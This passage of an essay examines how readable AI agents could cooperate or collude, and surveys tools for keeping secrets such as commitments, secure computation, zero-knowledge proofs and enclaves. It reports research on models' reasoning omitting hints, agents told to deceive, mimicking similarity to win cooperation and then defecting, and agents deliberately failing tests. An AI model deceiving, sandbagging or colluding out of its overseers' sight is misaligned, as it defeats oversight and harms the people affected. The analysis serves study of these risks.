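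The second example is a pair of shops that promise to match each other's prices. Suppose an item costs each shop $300 and 100 customers would pay up to $500 for it. If both shops charge $500, each sells 50 and earns $10,000. Without the promise, a shop that cut its price to $490 would win every customer and earn $19,000, so competition would push the price down towards $300. With the promise, the other shop would match the cut immediately, and each would earn $9,500. Neither shop has a reason to cut its price, so the customers together pay up to $20,000 more than they would under competition.

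The lawyers and the shops both commit to cooperate only with those who do likewise. This helps the public in one case and harms it in the other because different people lose from the cooperation. Sealed bids and secret ballots work partly because members of a bidding ring, or buyers and sellers of votes, cannot trust one another. The ability to read each other's plans, which lets players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, would also strengthen bidding rings and make votes easier to sell.

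These harmful agreements may gain more from transparency than lawful ones, because contracts can already make many lawful agreements binding. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to help language models cooperate, includes contracts in which players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose A and B agree that whoever defects pays the other 3. A player who defects alone then keeps only 2, while a player who cooperates gets 3 whatever the other does, so both cooperate without having to read each other.

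Courts will not enforce a contract to rig an auction or sell a vote, but readable programs can enforce such agreements themselves. Readable programs could also help where courts have no power, for example between two countries that would both like to build fewer missiles, or where a promise such as "be reasonable" is too vague for a judge to enforce.

Full transparency would also give the public some protection. If customers and regulators could read the shops' agents, they would find the rule that kept the price at $500, which would be much better evidence of collusion than a pair of similar prices. The public is worst off when the participants can read one another but outsiders cannot. Companies could create this situation by sharing their agents' code with trading partners and keeping it confidential from everyone else.

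### How readable AI agents are now

Today's AI agents are far from fully transparent to one another. Many developers keep secret their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and normally only the people who run an agent can see its private instructions. Often an outsider can only ask questions and observe the answers. Publishing the weights would reveal less than publishing the code of an ordinary program, because large neural networks are hard to interpret.

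An agent also needs to know which model it is dealing with. It can ask, but the answer would be unverified. A secure enclave could prove that a particular model is running, but knowing the model's name would not be enough to predict the agent's behavior. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two companies' agents could therefore behave differently even if they use the same model.

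Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can be an incomplete account of their plans. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These are older models, and a multiple-choice test differs from a negotiation, but an agent that relied on the written reasoning would often have missed the hint that changed the answer. Models may also work out what they should do and then fail to do it, as happened when researchers asked them to randomise.

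Agents can avoid some of these problems by writing a short program and letting it act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

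Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each new match, the agents could read their opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to deceive their opponents when useful, but those agents did not score much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon switched from programs that analysed the opponent's code to simpler ones that responded to the opponent's past moves.

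Readable code did not guarantee cooperation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate competition over many generations, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced both. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to interpret other agents' strategies, but describes them as approximate interpreters, which means they may misread a strategy.

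An agent that cannot read its opponent may still be able to predict it by assuming they think alike. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 3s to A on average, and defecting is worth 1, so A does better by cooperating if s is above one-third. If B instead makes the opposite choice from A with probability 1 − s, s has to be above about 71% for cooperating to be better.

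Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. A's choice is evidence of what B will do, but does not cause B's choice. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice should count would defect even against a perfect copy.

Kundu and colleagues found a similar division among AI models. Nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar they were to their opponent, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the score rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of trials when the score was 80%, but it never cooperated at 100%. Each score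 was tested only ten times, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated it as high and cooperated more reliably than when they were given scores calculated from test results. An agent that only appeared to think like its opponent might therefore win its cooperation and then defect.

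## Ways to keep secrets among agents that can be inspected

Hiding an act achieves little if others can read the reasons for it. Suppose Ann values an item at 80 and always bids half her value. She can seal her bid of 40, but a rival who reads the 80 in her agent's instructions and knows how the agent bids can work out the bid. Ann therefore has to hide her value too. A tax office, by contrast, can publish its goal and its plan without revealing whom it will audit, because it can draw the audit list after the returns are in.

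Cryptography, special hardware and trusted people can all restore some concealment, but each needs at least one place that others cannot read, such as a private memory or a sealed chip, so they help only when agents can read a lot about one another but not everything.

### Locked bids

In a commit-and-reveal scheme, Ann commits to a bid before the deadline and reveals it afterwards. Her agent joins the bid to a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. Ann publishes only this code before the deadline. Afterwards she publishes the bid and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. If the code were made from the bid alone, Ben could find her bid by running every whole number from 0 to 100 through the function until one matched.

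Bidders no longer have to trust an official to keep their bids secret, so a corrupt official has no bids to sell before the deadline. They still have to trust the hash function and the public record of when each code arrived. The same method can commit a seller to a minimum price, or a tax office to an audit plan, before either is revealed.

The main weakness is that Ann can refuse to unlock a bid. Suppose she submits bids of 40 and 60 under two names. If Ben unlocks his bid first and it is 30, she can unlock only the 40 and save 20. The auctioneer can prevent this by demanding a deposit of more than 20 for each bid and keeping it if the bidder fails to unlock. Unlocking also shows everyone the losing bids, which helps colluding bidders check that they all kept to their agreement.

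### Sugar beet contracts in Denmark

Secure computation avoids revealing the losing bids by letting several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can see. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes its first large practical use, an auction of Danish sugar beet contracts in January 2008.

Several thousand farmers grew beets for Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed them. When the EU cut its support for beet growing, contracts needed to move to the farmers who could use them most profitably. But Danisco could learn from the bids for them how productive each farmer was, and use that when it renegotiated the farmers' contracts. Leaving Danisco out was not acceptable, because it administered the contracts, some of which secured farmers' debts to it.

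The organisers therefore split the auctioneer's job among three servers, one each for Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 50 tons at some price. His computer picks a random number, say 7, and adds it to 50 once, twice and three times, which gives 57, 64 and 71. Each server receives one of these figures. A second farmer wants 30 tons and draws 12, so the servers receive 42, 54 and 66. Each server adds up its own figures, giving totals of 99, 118 and 137. The totals rise by 19 each time, so the figure before 99 must be 80, which is the total demand. The real system used arithmetic that made any single figure look completely random.

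The 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) puts the number of bids at about 2,400, since a farmer could bid both to buy and to sell. The servers found the price at which total supply matched demand by comparing the two at the middle price, then at the middle of the remaining half, and so on, which took only about 12 comparisons. They then revealed that price and how much each farmer would trade at it, but almost nothing about what farmers would have done at other prices. Bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

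The farmers had to trust that all three organisations would follow the procedure and that no two would combine their figures, since any two could have reconstructed every bid. Bogetoft and colleagues considered a cheaper design in which one party removes the names and another decrypts the bids. They rejected it because the decrypted bids would still show what farmers as a group were willing to pay, which is useful to a company with no competitors. In a survey after bidding, 78% of the farmers who answered said that keeping their bids confidential was important.

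*Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (Bogetoft and Nielsen, 2010) lists voting and negotiation among the technique's other possible uses. Negotiation is harder, because the result can reveal what the other side entered. If the system sets the price halfway between the limits the two sides enter, a buyer who enters 80 and gets a price of 50 knows that the seller entered 20. The system also gives neither side a reason to enter its true limit.

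Elections can divide trust in a similar way. In a scheme that *Secrecy and Verifiability* describes, officials add up encrypted votes without decrypting any of them, and five trustees share the key that unlocks the total. Any three trustees can use the key, so three corrupt ones could read every ballot, while two would learn nothing. The schemes in that survey also rely on mathematics that a powerful quantum computer could break. Someone who copies the encrypted ballots today might therefore read them decades later, when the votes might still matter, unlike old bids for beet contracts.

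### Proving a budget without stating it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer with $1,000 might want to show a seller that she can pay $700 without letting him know that she has more.

A simple scheme, short of a full zero-knowledge proof, shows how this is possible. The buyer's bank picks a random number, runs it through a hash function 1,000 times, once for each dollar she has, and signs the final code. It gives her the random number. To prove that she has at least $700, she runs the number through the function 300 times and gives the seller the result. He runs that through another 700 times and gets the code the bank signed. A buyer with only $600 could not do this, because she would have to run the function backwards. The seller cannot tell how many times the buyer ran it, so the proof looks the same whether she has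 $700 or $7,000. Full zero-knowledge proofs use more advanced mathematics but can prove far more complicated statements.

The seller has to trust the bank that signed the code, and the buyer has to limit how many questions she answers. If the seller can keep asking for proof of different amounts, such as $850 and then $990, ten well-chosen questions are enough to find any budget up to $1,000 to the nearest dollar. The buyer's agent should therefore offer a proof only for a price both sides have already agreed on.

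### Sealed chips and trusted outsiders

In a secure enclave, the chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Two bargaining agents can check the signed hash to confirm that the enclave runs the program they agreed on. They then send it their limits in encrypted form, and it announces only whether a deal is possible and at what price. NDAI agreements use enclaves similarly to sell ideas.

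Both sides have to trust the manufacturer and the program. Security researchers have extracted secrets from commercial enclaves, for instance by measuring how long operations take. An attacker who obtains the signing key could do even more harm by passing off a fake enclave as a real one. Someone also has to install, update and back up the machine, so parties with conflicting interests still have to agree on who maintains it. Bogetoft and colleagues raise this objection and would prefer each party in a secure computation to use sealed hardware to protect its own share.

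A trusted mediator needs no special technology. Both sides reveal their limits in confidence, and the mediator proposes a price. In the experiment with AI negotiators, mediators that knew everyone's values came close to the best possible result. But both sides have to trust the mediator to be honest and discreet, and the stamp auctioneer betrayed that trust when he charged an elderly customer his full bids. The Danish organisers considered paying a consultancy to run the auction, but it would have been expensive, and they would still have had to agree on who could see the bids and who was responsible for a leak. A mediator among readable agents would also have to be unreadable, which would make it an obvious target for bribery.

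### Why silence gives people away

Coarse disclosure is simpler than any of these methods. An exam board can tell employers that a candidate got a B without saying whether the mark was 70 or 79. This works only if employers trust the board's grading and candidates can't prove their exact marks. If they could, a candidate with 79 would do so, and employers would think less of everyone who showed only the B.

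Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with closed boxes of apples who cannot lie about how many each contains. If she says that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven she would have said "at least seven". More generally, when a speaker who cannot lie chooses to be vague, listeners should assume the worst case that the statement allows.

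Staying silent fails for the same reason. Suppose five job applicants have qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can prove theirs for free. An employer pays applicants who prove their quality an amount equal to it, and pays each silent applicant the average quality of everyone who stays silent.

| Round | Who is silent at the start | Their average | Who speaks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
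| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Only the weakest applicant stays silent, which identifies them. Economists call this unravelling. Nobody forced the applicant with 40 to speak, but once the others had spoken, staying silent would have left them 10 worse off.

In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) argues that the right to control one's own information can destroy privacy in this way. Drivers who let an American insurer monitor their cars could get up to 25% off their premiums, and Peppet expects insurers eventually to treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving. An executive whose company was installing iris scanners in Leon, Mexico, said, "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help."

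### What stops the unravelling

Grossman's argument requires that sellers cannot lie, that buyers can check claims for free, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported.

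The cost of proof can also stop the unravelling partway. If proof costs each applicant 15, the 80 and the 100 still speak up, and then the 60 does, but the 40 stays silent, because silence pays 30 and proof would leave only 25. If the employer instead assumed from the start that every silent applicant was a 20, the 40 would speak up too, because 25 is better than 20. Partial and complete unravelling are therefore both stable. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that complete unravelling remains possible unless some people's cost of disclosure exceeds what they gain by not being taken for the worst, which here means a cost above 20.

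People who have proof of their quality can also hide among those who don't. Suppose half the applicants at each level have no proof and cannot prove that they lack it. The 20s and 40s who do have proof can then stay silent too, because the average quality of the silent group is about 51. The 60s with proof still show it, but the unravelling goes no lower.

Peppet reviews evidence that people do not always assume the worst when someone withholds information. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressings labelled them and makers of fattier ones did not, perhaps because shoppers could not tell how bad an unlabelled dressing might be. Norms can also help people withhold information. Where colleges made admission test scores optional, some women and African American applicants withheld respectable scores, possibly because they considered the test unfair. But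 Peppet doubts that these exceptions will protect privacy against insurers and employers, who know what silence means and can check claims ever more cheaply.

AI agents would probably weaken these limits further, since they can check claims quickly and need not be naive about silence. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models agents whose traits can be hidden or understated but not faked. For example, a capable agent can fail a test on purpose, but a weak one cannot pass it. Secrecy would then unravel among agents that want to look capable, as with the applicants. But no agent could prove that it lacked an ability, because a more capable one could produce the same results.

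### Bans on asking, telling and using

If disclosure is voluntary and easy, some secrets will survive only if the law requires everyone to keep them. The secret ballot is the clearest case. If voters could show their marked ballots to a landlord, those who had voted as he wished would do so, and he could evict the rest. The polling booth protects dissenters only because no voter can prove how they voted, including those who voted as the landlord wished.

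People can sometimes make themselves unable to disclose their own secrets. Peppet cites a proposal that presidents keep encrypted diaries that even they cannot open during their lifetimes. A president who refused to release an ordinary diary would look guilty, but nobody can infer guilt from a president's silence if the president has no key.

Peppet compares three kinds of legal rule:

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
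|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | Employers may not ask job applicants about disabilities | Applicants with good news volunteer it |
| Don't tell | Banks may not publish their examiners' reports | It restricts speech, and people find other signals |
| Don't use | Health insurers may not set prices by genetic results | It is hard to pass and to enforce |

A ban on asking does little against unravelling, because the applicants whom employers favour benefit from raising the subject themselves. A ban on telling is stronger. If healthy banks could publish good reports, customers would desert the others, including some that could have recovered with help. But for ordinary people, such a ban would forbid putting true facts on a CV. A ban can also fail even if everyone obeys it. For example, American colleges that promise to ignore financial need can admit more of the students who apply early, who are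 less likely to need aid.

Peppet thinks bans on using information are the most effective, and among transparent agents they might be the only bans that still work, because agents that could read each other wouldn't need to ask for information or disclose it. A regulator who could read a lender's agent could also check whether it had used a forbidden fact, which is very difficult with a human loan officer.

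All three rules cost some people money. The economist George Stigler pointed out that when lenders find it harder to tell borrowers apart, they treat good and bad risks alike, so careful borrowers have a reason to oppose the rule.

### Proof against deniability

A voter can take a bribe and still vote freely because the buyer cannot check how they voted. Technology that lets honest agents prove what they did takes away that freedom. An enclave's signature could prove to a seller that Ann's agent runs an honest bidding program, and the same kind of signature could prove to Ben, a member of her bidding ring, that her agent will bid low as agreed. Dark DAOs would use enclaves to make sure that people who sell their votes vote as promised.

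Encryption has a similar side effect, because the random number used to encrypt a vote can serve as a receipt for it. In a small example from *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a voter's computer combines a vote for candidate 2 with the random number 3 and publishes the encrypted ballot as the pair 10 and 12. With large enough numbers, nobody can work out the vote from the published ballot. But if the voter gives a vote buyer the 2 and the 3, the buyer can repeat the calculation and check that it produces the same ballot. An agent with a readable memory would reveal this receipt whether it wanted to or not.

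Cryptographers can design proofs that convince only the intended recipient, because everyone else knows the recipient could have forged them. A firm could use one to satisfy a regulator without giving competitors anything they could rely on. These proofs don't prevent vote buying, because the buyer would be the recipient. An election office could instead require agents to vote on machines it controls and to leave without any signature, random number or memory of the vote. That would recreate the secrecy of the polling booth, but voters would have to trust the office's machines to record what their agents chose.

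### Proofs that miss the dispute

Even an honest proof may not persuade two sides to trade. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, considers a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a share of an item's value, and a buyer's agent that insists on one. Say both shares are 20%. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 100, it charges 80. If the buyer's agent estimates it at 90, it will pay at most 72, so they do not trade, even though both follow the same fairness rule.

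Proof that the seller's agent kept its promise does not help here, because the buyer does not dispute that. Evidence for the seller's estimate might help. If the two agents pooled what they knew and agreed on a value of 95, the price and the buyer's maximum would both be 76. In other cases the buyer accepts the estimate but suspects that the seller's agent ignored its own rule, so only proof that it followed the rule will help. Xie therefore concludes that verification restores trade only when it covers the disputed claim.

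The right proof can also change what people tell their agents to do. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller who cannot prove restraint lets its agent charge whatever earns the most, and the buyer responds with a strict limit. Once the seller can prove restraint, it promises a moderate price and the buyer relaxes the limit. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before subtracting the cost of the proof. The result is theoretical, and Xie chose the figures. More proof is not always better in the model, because evidence that a buyer values something highly can justify charging that buyer more.

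### What else the shields hide

Each of these methods protects guilty secrets as well as innocent ones. Ann and Ben's bidding ring has to find out which of them values an item more, but each has a reason to lie to the other. A program in an enclave could read both agents' valuations, choose the winner and pay the loser, while the seller would see only two ordinary bids. A company could also prevent inspection of an agent whose aims would alarm the public, and say it was protecting trade secrets.

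One way to limit this harm is to publish the rules Ann's agent uses to bid but hide what the item is worth to her. Anyone could then see an instruction to bid low whenever Ben's agent does. This works for a short program but is much harder with a neural network, where the same weights may hold both its aims and what it knows.

Another possibility is to let any three trustees together unlock the records when a court orders it. Investigators could then look for a bidding ring without publishing every bid. But the trustees could also open the records for a government that wants to know who voted against it.
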